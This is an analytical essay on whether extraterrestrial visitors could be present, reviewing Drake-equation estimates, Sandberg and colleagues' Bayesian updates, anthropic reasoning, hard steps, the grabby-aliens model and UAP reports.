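| Suitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of suitable planets on which life begins | From practically none to all |
| Fraction of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those with detectable technology | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

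The range for life's beginning does most of the work. They calculated this fraction as

f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where λ is how often life starts in a given volume of suitable material, V is the volume and t is the time available. The time could be anything from ten million to ten billion years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, since life might need a thin film on a warm rock and not a whole ocean. The rate λ is much worse. If life had to begin with molecules finding the right arrangement by random search, the wait would grow exponentially with the size of the molecule, so a small disagreement about size becomes an enormous disagreement about time. They therefore gave λVt, the average number of times that life starts on a planet, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It is centred on one start per planet and has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

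With these ranges the average N is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. (N is an expected number, so it can be less than 1.) N is below 1 with a probability of 52 per cent, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy. Lumina, a software company, rebuilt the model and got 48 per cent.

A result close to one half was almost inevitable. Half of the bell curve lies above one start per planet, where life is likely to begin on any suitable planet, and nearly all of the other half lies so far below it that the Galaxy would be empty. Moving the centre up by ten orders of magnitude lowers the 52 per cent chance of an empty Galaxy only to about 45 per cent. Keeping the centre and cutting the standard deviation from 50 orders of magnitude to five lowers it to about 30 per cent. The result therefore depends less on how easily we think life starts than on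 how uncertain we are about it.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also uses a second method, which avoids the 50-order-of-magnitude range that some readers may find excessive. It collects the values that earlier writers had used for each factor and recombines them at random. The published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 per cent are above 100, which would make an empty Galaxy practically impossible. But after the recombination, N is below 1 in 30 per cent of cases. The result is modest and fairly convincing because it uses only numbers that people in the field had already defended.

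### What happens when nobody turns up

These figures are priors. Sandberg and colleagues next applied Bayes' rule to several kinds of evidence, one at a time.

| Evidence | Probability that N is below 1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 52% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars that we have searched | 53% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% |
| No galaxy whose starlight a civilisation has captured | 66% |
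| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% |

Searching stars one by one has little effect on the estimates because it would probably have found something only if the Galaxy were very crowded. If 300 billion stars have a million civilisations between them, a perfect search of 1,000 stars still has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding none. With 100 million civilisations, the chance is 72 per cent.

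The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, because it bears on every civilisation that has ever existed, not only those alive today. Suppose one civilisation appears every 1,000 years and lasts for 1,000 years. N is then 1, and a radio search would almost certainly miss that one civilisation. But ten million will have appeared in ten billion years, and if each founded settlements that lasted, settlers would have reached Earth long ago.

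Two of the formulas in the 2018 preprint contain errors. If V is the volume of the Galaxy, the chance that no civilisation lies within a distance d should be

e^(−4πNd³/3V)

The preprint gives one minus this expression, which is the chance that somebody *is* within that distance. It would make our silent neighbourhood impossible in an empty Galaxy. For settlement, the preprint adds a term that keeps the chance of seeing no settlers above two thirds, however many civilisations have existed. The likelihood ratio could then never exceed 1.5, and the 52 per cent could rise only to about 62. The published 99.6 per cent fits the formula without that term:

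chance of no settlers ≈ e^(−(N/L) × (age of the Galaxy − time to cross it))

where N/L is the rate at which civilisations appear. The published results therefore seem sound, and only the printed formulas need correcting.

More seriously, this formula assumes that every civilisation spreads, that its settlements last and that we would notice them. If only one in ten million met all three conditions, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the ten million civilisations in the example would leave Earth unsettled. The 99.6 per cent is therefore the most that the absence of settlers could show.

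Sandberg and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing two ways of failing to detect a civilisation. An individual failure affects one observation, as when a civilisation is silent on the day we listen. Making more observations reduces the effect of such failures. If one star in a hundred had a civilisation and each observation had a 50 per cent chance of missing it, a search of 1,000 stars would still have only a 0.7 per cent chance of finding none.

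A systematic failure, such as interstellar settlement being impossible or every civilisation hiding in the same way, affects all the observations at once, so more observations don't help. A 10 per cent chance of systematic failure lowers the 99.6 per cent to about 90, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to about 67. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusions hold unless systematic failure is very likely. That is true of their main claim, that an empty Galaxy should not surprise us, but the 99.6 per cent figure is much more sensitive to the chance of systematic failure.

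### The chance that somebody is here now

None of these results is the probability of a visitor, which requires further guesses. For resident probes, one way to write it is

expected number here now = A × s × h × w

- A is the number of civilisations that have ever arisen in the Galaxy.
- s is the fraction of them that send out long-lasting probes.
- h is the average number of probes that each sender gets to the Solar System.
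- w is the chance that such a probe is still here.

An optimist might guess that there are a million civilisations, that a tenth of them send probes, that a tenth of those senders reach us, and that the probes never leave or break down. Multiplying these guesses gives 10,000 probes. A pessimist might guess one civilisation, and a thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth for the other three factors, which gives 10⁻⁸. None of these guesses is absurd.

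Suppose somebody who can't decide between them treats every order of magnitude from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁴ as equally likely. If the expected number is x, the chance of at least one probe is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is close to 1 when x is large and close to x when it is small. Four of the twelve orders of magnitude lie above 1, so the overall chance is about a third, or 35 per cent when calculated in full.

A pessimist may object that A could be far below 1, because life might begin on only one planet in 10³⁰. Lowering the bottom of the range to 10⁻³⁰ changes the answer to about 12 per cent, even though there is no new evidence.

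| Range starts at | Range ends at 100 | Ends at 10,000 | Ends at 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁸ | 23% | 35% | 52% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 7% | 12% | 22% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2% | 4% | 8% |

*Chance that at least one visitor is present, if every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely.*

Evidence changes these figures less than the choice of range does. If we would have noticed one probe in every thousand, then having noticed none makes it unlikely that there are many thousands. This lowers the 35 per cent to 28, whereas moving the bottom of the range lowered it to 12. Searching the Solar System might improve the evidence, but no foreseeable observation could show whether the range should stop at 10⁻⁸ or at 10⁻³⁰.

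### Crowded or empty?

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, turn the missing lower limit into an argument for pessimism. They treat the cosmos as a fixed number of seats, which could be planets or star systems. Civilisations appear in empty seats at one rate and die out in occupied seats at another. Once births and deaths balance, the fraction of seats that are occupied is

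F = r / (1 + r)

where r is the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied one. If r is a million, nearly every seat is full, and if r is a millionth, about one seat in a million is. Since r could have almost any size, they treat all its orders of magnitude as equally likely. F then almost always comes out very close to 0 or very close to 1. If r ranges from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, for example, only about a tenth of the range gives an F between 1 and 99 per cent.

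They compare this with a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone drops an unknown chemical into a long row of beakers of water. We should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the small differences between the beakers fell exactly at the point where dissolving becomes possible.

Kipping and Lewis reject the crowded case because we see no other civilisations and because Earth had none for most of its history. A search of 10,000 stars can then succeed only if r is well above 1 in 10,000 but not much above 1. They call this fine-tuning because r could just as well be 10⁻³⁰, in which case even a search of every star in the Galaxy would have only about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success.

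The argument is valid if r has no lower limit. But the corridor the optimist needs looks narrow only because the range around it is unlimited, so the argument depends on the same choice as the table above. To show how small r might be, Kipping and Lewis cite an estimate of 1 in 10⁷⁷ for amino acids forming a protein by chance. That estimate is weak evidence about r, because life need not have started with a modern protein that formed in one step.

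F is also a poor guide to visits. A galaxy with 100 billion seats and 1,000 civilisations has an F of 10⁻⁸, which makes it nearly empty, yet any of the thousand could have sent a probe here. The argument also covers only a population in balance, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) explains that it does not carry over directly to civilisations that expand. Kipping and Lewis's full universe is full of observers, but a universe overrun by expanding civilisations would have none.

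### Seven explanations in one model

In October 2026, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, built a simulation that covers most of the explanations at once. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, commissioned it. The write-up, *Where is everybody?* (2026), shares its title with Jones's 1985 report on Fermi's lunch. Claude chose a wide range for each unknown, drew random values to simulate two million universes, and sorted these into seven explanations. It then checked which universes fitted four observations: the timing of life on Earth, no visible settlers, no galaxies whose starlight someone has captured, and 60 years of radio silence.

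| Explanation | Before the evidence | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else in the visible universe | 26% | 39% |
| Nobody else in the Milky Way | 21% | 33% |
| Others exist but never spread from home | 10% | 16% |
| Others are spreading but have not arrived | 3% | 4% |
| Others are here but hard to spot | 3% | 4% |
| Others are here and hiding | 1% | 2% |
| Others have settled the Galaxy, and we could not miss them | 36% | Under 1% |

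The probability that we are alone, which combines the top two rows, rises from 47 to 73 per cent. Almost all of the rise comes from ruling out obvious settlement. Removing the 36 points assigned to it leaves 64, of which the original 47 make up 73 per cent. The other observations hardly change the proportions, so the 73 per cent mostly reflects Claude's starting assumptions with one explanation removed, as the write-up itself notes.

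Ruling out visible settlers makes every other explanation more likely, including hidden visitors, so the probability that somebody is here unnoticed rises from about 4 to about 7 per cent.

Claude then reran the analysis 400 times, varying its assumptions at random. The typical probability that we are alone fell to 56 per cent, and nine runs in ten gave between 26 and 78 per cent. The assumptions behind well-known views in the debate gave figures from 13 to 94 per cent. No assumption mattered more than the one about what we can infer from our own existence.

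Claude's figure is lower than the 99.6 per cent that Sandberg and colleagues got from the absence of settlement, mainly because Claude allowed for civilisations that stay at home or hide. Claude gave a 15 per cent probability to a barrier, such as impractical travel, that stops every civilisation from spreading. The model assumes that, without a barrier, at least about one civilisation in a hundred million expands permanently. We can't tell from the evidence whether there is a barrier or expansion is just very rare, so the 16 per cent for civilisations that never spread depends heavily on the probability given to a barrier and the minimum rate of expansion assumed without one.

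### Why the evidence constrains so little

The most basic problem is that we know of only one planet with life and one technological species. If we knew the history of 1,000 Earth-like planets, we could estimate how often life begins by counting. With only Earth, which had to have life for us to be here to study it, we can barely constrain the rate. A second origin of life in the Solar System, on Mars for instance, would make a rate as low as one planet in 10³⁰ indefensible, but we would still know little about how often technology follows. We also have no complete example of a civilisation's lifetime, since ours hasn't ended.

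Multiplying uncertain factors widens the range. Suppose an estimate has ten factors, and each could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. The highest and lowest possible products are then 20 orders of magnitude apart. The errors partly cancel, but nine out of ten combinations still fall across a range of about six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million. Estimating the probability of a visit takes more factors than estimating the number of civilisations, so its range is wider still.

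Evidence changes the estimates of some factors much more than others. When Sandberg and colleagues took the absence of settlement into account, their median for the fraction of planets on which life begins fell about 10³⁷-fold, while their median for the lifetime of civilisations hardly moved. The first of these is the factor we know least about, and it accounts for nearly all of the change. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that civilisations, including ours, are short-lived.

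Limits to technology would also affect every civilisation at once, so a large number of civilisations can't make up for our ignorance of those limits. Nobody has run a complex machine for even a thousand years, so we have little basis for saying whether the chance that no machine can survive an interstellar voyage is 30 per cent or 3 per cent.

We have no data on how common any motive is among other civilisations. If 1,000 civilisations have been able to come here, the expected number of senders is ten if one in a hundred wants to come, and 0.001 if one in a million does.

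Finally, the factors depend on one another, though most calculations treat them as independent. Sagan noted that shorter-lived civilisations would also be less likely to develop interstellar flight. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred lasts ten million years and the rest last 1,000, and that one in a hundred sends out probes throughout its life. If lifespan and probe-sending are independent, civilisations spend an average of about 1,000 years sending probes. If the long-lived civilisations are the ones that send them, the average is about 100,000 years.

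| Which civilisations send probes | Average years of probe-sending per civilisation |
| --- | --- |
| Only the long-lived ones | 100,000 |
| A random one in a hundred | About 1,000 |
| Only short-lived ones | 10 |

The fractions are the same in every row, but the results differ by a factor of 10,000. The top row would apply if only stable societies can build starships, and the bottom row would apply if starship technology tends to destroy its makers. Both ideas are plausible, and even knowing each fraction exactly would not tell us which is right.

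### Can we ask the experts?

One way to avoid this is to ask people who study the subject. Hughes (2026), in *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here's what convinced them*, reports that 86.6 per cent of astrobiologists in one survey agreed that life probably exists elsewhere in the Universe, and 58.2 per cent agreed that complex or intelligent life probably does.

These percentages are the shares of people who agreed, not probabilities. If every astrobiologist thought the chance of intelligent life elsewhere was 60 per cent, all of them might agree that it probably exists, and agreement in the survey would be 100 per cent.

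The question also covered the whole Universe, which has about 10²³ stars according to Hughes. If one star in 10¹² has a civilisation, the Universe has 100 billion of them, but the chance that our Galaxy contains another is only about 10 per cent. So someone can agree with the majority and still think we are probably alone in the Milky Way. A survey about intelligent life anywhere is even weaker evidence of what experts think about visits.

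Surveys are better evidence of how much experts disagree than of the value of N. If well-informed people give very different answers, anyone who claims to know N to within a factor of ten is probably overconfident. Sandberg and colleagues recombined published estimates to reflect this disagreement. But people who publish values for N, like people who become astrobiologists, may be more optimistic than other scientists. They also rely on the same evidence. The experts Hughes quotes cite the number of planets and how soon life appeared on Earth, and surveying more experts would not provide a second example of life.

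## What does our own existence tell us?

Humans could not have evolved on a planet without life, and almost certainly would not have evolved if another civilisation had taken over Earth 500 million years ago. Any species that evolves on its own planet and asks where everybody is will therefore find that nobody settled that planet early, however common settlers are elsewhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can be made only where observers exist.

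The effect can make Fact A much weaker evidence against settlers. Suppose that settlers, if they exist, reach a planet like Earth once in a billion years on average. The chance that none would come in 4.5 billion years is only 1.1 per cent, so an unsettled Earth seems to multiply the odds against such settlers by 90. But if we take it as given that humans evolved, only the absence of settlers since then counts as evidence. The chance that none would arrive in the last 300,000 years is 99.97 per cent, so their absence multiplies the odds against them by only 1.0003.

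This applies only to visitors who would have prevented us from evolving. Settlers who mined the asteroids and left Earth alone would not have prevented it, so not seeing any is still evidence that none came, to the extent that we would have noticed them.

### Two universes

Should we take our existence as given? Suppose two universes seem equally probable, and each has 1,000 planets where an intelligent species will evolve if nobody interferes. In the empty universe, nobody travels between the stars, so all 1,000 species evolve. In the settled universe, settlers took 900 of the planets early on, so only 100 of them evolve. We know that nobody settled Earth early on, and we want to know which universe we are in.

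If we take our existence as given, the odds stay even. In both universes, a species like ours finds that no other civilisation has settled its planet, so that observation doesn't favour either universe.

Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it predicts. The reasoning is that we might never have existed, and we are more likely to exist if there are more such observers. The empty universe has 1,000 species like ours and the settled one has 100, so the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the empty universe, or 91 per cent to 9.

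Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from a group of observers who actually exist, called the reference class. If this class contains only species that evolved on their own planets, every member sees an unsettled planet, and the odds between the empty and settled universes stay even. If it also contains the settlers, and every planet has the same population, only one observer in ten in the settled universe lives on an unsettled planet. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the empty universe. If each settled planet has 1,000 times as many people as ours, the odds are about 9,000 to 1.

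Self-indication and this wider form of self-sampling agree here only by coincidence. Suppose that intelligent life arises 100 times as often in the settled universe, which may be why it has settlers. That universe then has 100,000 suitable planets, and if settlers take 90 per cent of them, species like ours still arise on the other 10,000.

| Rule | Probability of the empty universe if life is equally common in both | If life is 100 times as common in the settled universe |
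| --- | --- | --- |
| Our existence as given | 50% | 50% |
| Self-sampling, without settlers | 50% | 50% |
| Self-sampling, with settlers | 91% | 91% |
| Self-indication | 91% | 9% |

Self-sampling depends on the share of observers who are in our situation, while self-indication depends on how many such observers there are. In a mostly settled universe, observers like us can be a small share of the total and still be numerous.

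Claude's simulation in *Where is everybody?* (2026) took our existence as given and put the probability that we are alone at 73 per cent. That probability falls to 54 per cent if we reason as though we were one person picked at random from all civilisations, and to below 1 per cent under the self-indication assumption. Random picking also raises the probability that others exist but never left home from 16 to 45 per cent. The probability that others have spread is then only about 1 per cent, because if they had, almost everybody would belong to a civilisation that spread.

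### Why neither rule has won

Self-sampling gives a different answer for each reference class, and nobody has a principled way to choose the class. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, imagines a Himalayan villager who knows that her village of 100 people is the highest in the world. She thinks the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. If she reasons as though she were drawn at random from all people, her chance of being among the highest 100 is a thousand times lower in the larger population. She should therefore become almost certain that the world has only a few million people, which is absurd.

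Self-indication has the opposite problem. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one predicts a universe with a trillion times as many galaxies, the rule makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable before anyone has tested either theory. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. Neal, whose method gives much the same results as self-indication, replies that nobody knows how to assign prior probabilities to the size of the universe. This weakens the objection but does not show that the result is right.

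Neal also shows that the rule is less extreme when civilisations can interfere with one another. Let p measure how readily intelligent species arise, and let Kp be the expected number of species that would have prevented us from existing, or at least made themselves known to us. The chance that we exist, unaware of anybody else, is then proportional to

p × e^(−Kp)

A small p makes our evolution unlikely, and a large p makes interference likely. The probability that we evolve without interference is greatest when Kp is 1. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should therefore expect that about one species would have interfered, and should not be surprised that none did.

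*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* applies the same reasoning to self-replicating machines that spread between galaxies and make the regions they reach uninhabitable. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light, about one launch for every million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Self-indication favours a universe that is about 63 per cent full, while self-sampling, applied to observers in untouched regions, favours no particular fraction.

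A milder position treats our existence as evidence without giving ever more weight to more crowded universes. The physicist Daniel Whitmire argues that we should judge old evidence by how probable it was beforehand. If a coin has landed heads ten times, we don't say that the result was certain because it has already happened. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, use this argument to reject any estimate that gives less than a 5 per cent chance of even one civilisation in the observable universe. When they applied this limit to their reconstruction of Sandberg and colleagues' model, the probability that we are alone fell from 48 to 32 per cent for the Galaxy and from 26 to 2.4 per cent for the observable universe.

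The coin comparison is imperfect, because somebody would have been there to see tails. The limit also depends on counting only the observable universe, the part whose light has had time to reach us. If the whole universe is a billion times larger, a billionth as many civilisations per galaxy would be enough to make one likely somewhere. The limit then falls a billionfold, and we could easily be alone in the part we can see.

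### Life's early start

Life appeared early in Earth's history, and many scientists take this as a sign that it begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strong a sign it is. If life begins easily, an early start is practically certain. If it hardly ever begins, we can only be on one of the rare planets where it began soon enough for intelligent beings to evolve, and it could have begun at any point before that deadline. The likelihood ratio in favour of an easy start is therefore roughly

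time within which life had to begin / time within which it did begin

In the optimistic case, life took 200 million years to begin and could have taken 3 billion, a ratio of 15. In a conservative case, it took 800 million years and could have taken only 900 million, a ratio of 1.1.

In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) repeated the analysis with newer dates. A 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. That makes the optimistic case look realistic. With this date, Kipping's formula gives odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, compared with about 4 to 1 using fossils from 3.7 billion years ago.

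Odds of 13 to 1 would raise an even chance that life starts easily to 93 per cent, but someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against would still be at 77 to 1 against. Kipping notes that the result depends on a recent dating of early life that may not hold up, and that conditions like Earth's may be very rare. Life's early start is therefore fairly good evidence that life starts easily on planets just like ours, but weak evidence that life is common, and even weaker evidence that anybody could visit us.

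### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the selection effect to argue that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared after about half of the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason for evolution and the burning of stars to take similar lengths of time, since the two have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared sooner. Carter thought Earth better fitted the other possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would tend to produce it late.

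He suggested that the delay came from hard steps, which are developments that intelligence requires but that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in order by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the gaps between them are equal on average, however hard each step is.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use this spacing to estimate the number of steps. They give Earth 5.4 billion habitable years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives about five gaps, with four steps between them. The same calculation with the 400 million years that life took to appear gives 12 or 13 steps. They take six as a conservative middle estimate, and note that the number would be larger if some steps happened before Earth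 formed or are still to come.

We can't infer how hard the steps are from their spacing, though their difficulty matters much more for the number of visitors. If each of six steps takes ten times a planet's habitable lifetime on average, roughly one planet in 720 million completes them all, and ten billion suitable planets would produce about 14 civilisations. If each step takes 100 times the lifetime, one planet in 720 trillion completes them all, and we are almost certainly alone in the Galaxy.

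Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps at all. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. They are spaced roughly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, and each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues explain this apparent uniqueness in two other ways:

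- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that it had happened twice.
- The first lineage to take a step may have prevented others from following. Early life filled the oceans and later filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

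They suggest that humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to develop the conditions complex life needs, such as enough oxygen. On this view, intelligence may be a likely outcome on a planet like ours. They don't claim to have disproved hard steps, and their alternative leaves part of Carter's puzzle unsolved. Humans appeared when 70 to 80 per cent of Earth's habitable time had passed, and if geology determined when they could appear, it is a coincidence that this happened so late in that period. The coincidence is small, though, so the fact that an event happened only once is weak evidence that it was improbable.

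### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues combine hard steps with large-scale settlement by "grabby" civilisations, which expand steadily, last, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. They begin by asking why humanity appeared so early. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing intelligence. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times as long. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, we are among the earliest 11 per cent.

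Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no new species can evolve on an untouched planet, so every species like ours must appear before then. We would be early if the universe stayed empty for its whole future, but not compared with the shorter time available before it fills.

The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we already know.

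| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How steeply the rate of new grabby civilisations rises with time | The number of hard steps in Earth's history | Time to the power of about 6 (plausibly 3 to 12) |
| How often they appear | Our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Roughly one per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | We see none in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

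The second estimate treats our date as typical of the dates on which grabby civilisations begin. It assumes only that we might become one, and Hanson and colleagues compare this to judging a planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump. The third estimate depends on another selection effect. A slowly expanding civilisation would be visible long before it arrived, and the region it occupied would usually look much larger than the full Moon. One that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so most species that have not yet been reached see no sign of such a civilisation.

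With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Given the paper's count of galaxies, this means neighbouring civilisations start roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expand too, they will meet another civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

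### What the model implies for quiet visitors

Any visitor in our past would have been a quiet civilisation, meaning one that does not expand, does not last or does not visibly change its surroundings. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilisations start as quiet ones, and calculate how many quiet ones there must be for each grabby one before we should expect any near us. With six hard steps, the ratio must exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation in the history of the Galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years each, the ratio must exceed ten million for us to expect one that is active now.

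If the ratio is 100, the expected number of other civilisations in the Galaxy's history is at most 0.01. If one in a hundred of them sends a lasting probe to the Solar System, the chance that such a probe has ever come here is about 1 in 10,000. A ratio of a million would make visits likely, but would also mean that a civilisation like ours has only a one in a million chance of ever spreading widely.

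This calculation is of little help in judging the zoo hypothesis, because the model assumes it is false. Ivliev questions the assumption that expansion must be visible, since machines could spread without capturing starlight. If they also left living planets alone, they would not set a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear, and they could be in the Solar System now. The model would then no longer explain why we appeared so early, but that would not count against the presence of visitors.

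### Objections to the grabby model

The most serious objection is that the model depends on hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right, the chance of intelligence does not rise steeply with time, and the date of our appearance needs much less explaining. The puzzle also disappears if planets around small stars cannot support advanced life, perhaps because flares strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might develop in many ways, including on ocean worlds, which would suffer less from such problems. Nobody has found life on any planet of a small star, so neither side has evidence.

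Kipping and Lewis object that a universe with filled and empty regions conflicts with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales. This is a weaker objection, because regions scattered at random would still look alike on average. They do count it as an advantage that searches of distant galaxies could test the model. If grabby civilisations change their regions only slightly, Hanson and colleagues expect astronomers to find long circular borders across the sky.

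Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, studied expanding civilisations with self-indication and needed neither hard steps nor a typical date. The rule favours a high rate of civilisations, because that makes species like ours more common, but not so high that they would have overrun our galaxy. If they expand at speed v, the results are very simple:

chance that at least one is visible = 1 − (v/c)³

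expected number visible = (c/v)³ − 1

If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the chance of seeing at least one is 88 per cent and the expected number visible is seven. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Searches have found none, so anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption should conclude that expansion is very fast, hard to see or impossible.

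These formulas are suspiciously independent of everything else. Olson started with no estimate of how often civilisations arise, and the rule alone narrowed the rate to a range of about three orders of magnitude, however wide the starting range. He considers self-indication the weakest part of his argument. His calculation implies that, on average, about half the universe is already full, which is close to Hanson and colleagues' figure. The agreement is only modest support, since both calculations assume that expanding civilisations exist and that the date we appeared is a guide to how often they arise.

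Self-indication also weakens the case against quiet visitors. Hanson and colleagues note that it favours higher ratios of quiet to grabby civilisations, in direct proportion to the ratio. Someone who initially thought a ratio of 100 was a thousand times more probable than a ratio of 100,000 would end up thinking them equally probable. Nor does self-indication count against visitors who watch without interfering, because they do not reduce the number of species like ours. A person who accepts self-indication should therefore take hidden visitors much more seriously than one who takes our existence as given, even though both have the same evidence about the Solar System.

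## Do reports of unidentified objects change the odds?

The arguments so far all start from the fact that we know of no visitors. Some people think witnesses have been reporting them for decades, as unidentified flying objects or, in current official language, unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). Thorstad (2023), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby aliens. Hanson estimates that there have been more than 100,000 reports worldwide since 1940. He thinks about 5 per cent are "strong", because they have many witnesses, reliable witnesses or physical evidence. He guesses that at least a thousand of these also describe abilities far beyond those of any known aircraft.

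### Four explanations

Hanson compares four explanations for the hardest cases: mistakes, hoaxes, secret human craft and visitors. Each one needs a prior and a likelihood, which is the probability that we would have such cases if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule then gives

odds on visitors = (prior × likelihood for visitors) / (sum of prior × likelihood for the other three)

Hanson claims special expertise on only one of these eight numbers, the prior for visitors. In 2021 he put it at 1 in 10,000 or more, and in 2026 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For the visitor hypothesis to reach even odds, the evidence must therefore be 1,000 to 10,000 times as probable under it as under the three rival hypotheses together.

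Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probabilities are 90 per cent for mistakes, 9 per cent for hoaxes, 1 per cent for secret craft and 0.01 per cent for visitors. Suppose also that visitors would certainly produce a case as strange as the best one on record, while the probability is 1 in 10,000 for hoaxers and 1 in 1,000 for secret craft.

| Chance that mistakes alone would produce such a case | Resulting probability of visitors |
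| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |

Hanson's prior can therefore lead to almost any conclusion, depending mainly on how often people and instruments make spectacular mistakes. He thinks they rarely do, because most such mistakes would require something close to gross incompetence, and he considers hoaxes and visitors the most likely explanations of the hardest cases. Thorstad fairly objects that Hanson gives no argument that such mistakes are rare, although mistakes usually explain sightings of ghosts and Bigfoot.

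### Visitors from a sibling star

Hanson's prior has to explain how visitors could be here when the rest of the sky looks empty. If civilisations are as rare as his grabby model implies, an unrelated one is unlikely to be nearby. He therefore proposes a related one. Stars form in groups, and rocks might carry microbes between the young planets of such a group, a process called panspermia. Life on Earth would then have cousins around the Sun's sibling stars, however rare life is elsewhere. The scenario has four steps, and Hanson gives each at least a 10 per cent chance if the steps before it happened:

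1. Life began on some other planet long ago and seeded the group of stars in which the Sun formed.
2. A planet of one of those stars produced a long-lived civilisation long before we appeared.
3. That civilisation chose not to expand, and it came here to stop us from expanding too.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows the kind of encounters that people report.

Multiplying the four gives 1 in 10,000.

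Nobody has found life that crossed from one planetary system to another, so the first step is a guess. Hard steps slightly support it, because a long chain of improbable developments is more likely to be complete if it began before the Earth existed.

The second step requires most of the improbable developments to have happened before the seeding. Suppose the Sun's siblings included 100 planets as suitable as Earth. If six hard steps still lay ahead of them, and each took ten times a planet's habitable lifetime on average, the chance that any of the 100 would complete them in time is about 1 in 7 million. If each step took one lifetime on average, the chance is about 6 per cent. Hanson's 10 per cent is therefore possible only if the steps that took place on Earth were barely hard.

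The third step requires only one civilisation to make a choice, so Hart's objection that every civilisation would have to agree does not apply. But that civilisation must keep to its choice. If the visitors arrived 500 million years ago, their policy needed a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving each million years to have a 10 per cent chance of lasting until now. Hanson thinks such restraint is more likely if civilisations tend to form strong world governments.

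Small changes to the probability of each step have a large effect on the product. If each step had a 3 per cent chance, the prior would be about 1 in 1.2 million. But the sibling star is only one way visitors could get here, and any other way would add to the total probability.

### Why hide so badly?

The fourth step drew the most criticism. Hanson defended his 10 per cent by saying that we can't expect to predict how an alien civilisation would behave. His critics replied that ignorance should make the number smaller. With no other information, we might give each of two possibilities about 50 per cent, but if visitors could behave in thousands of ways, we would give each one a tiny probability. One of those ways is to show themselves often enough to start rumours but never clearly enough to settle the matter.

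Hanson answered that human societies do things that seem to do them no good, such as fighting wars and ceasing to have children, and that people's actions often look pointless until we see what they are signalling. He also suggested that visitors might show themselves but refuse to talk if they wanted us to accept their superior power without panicking.

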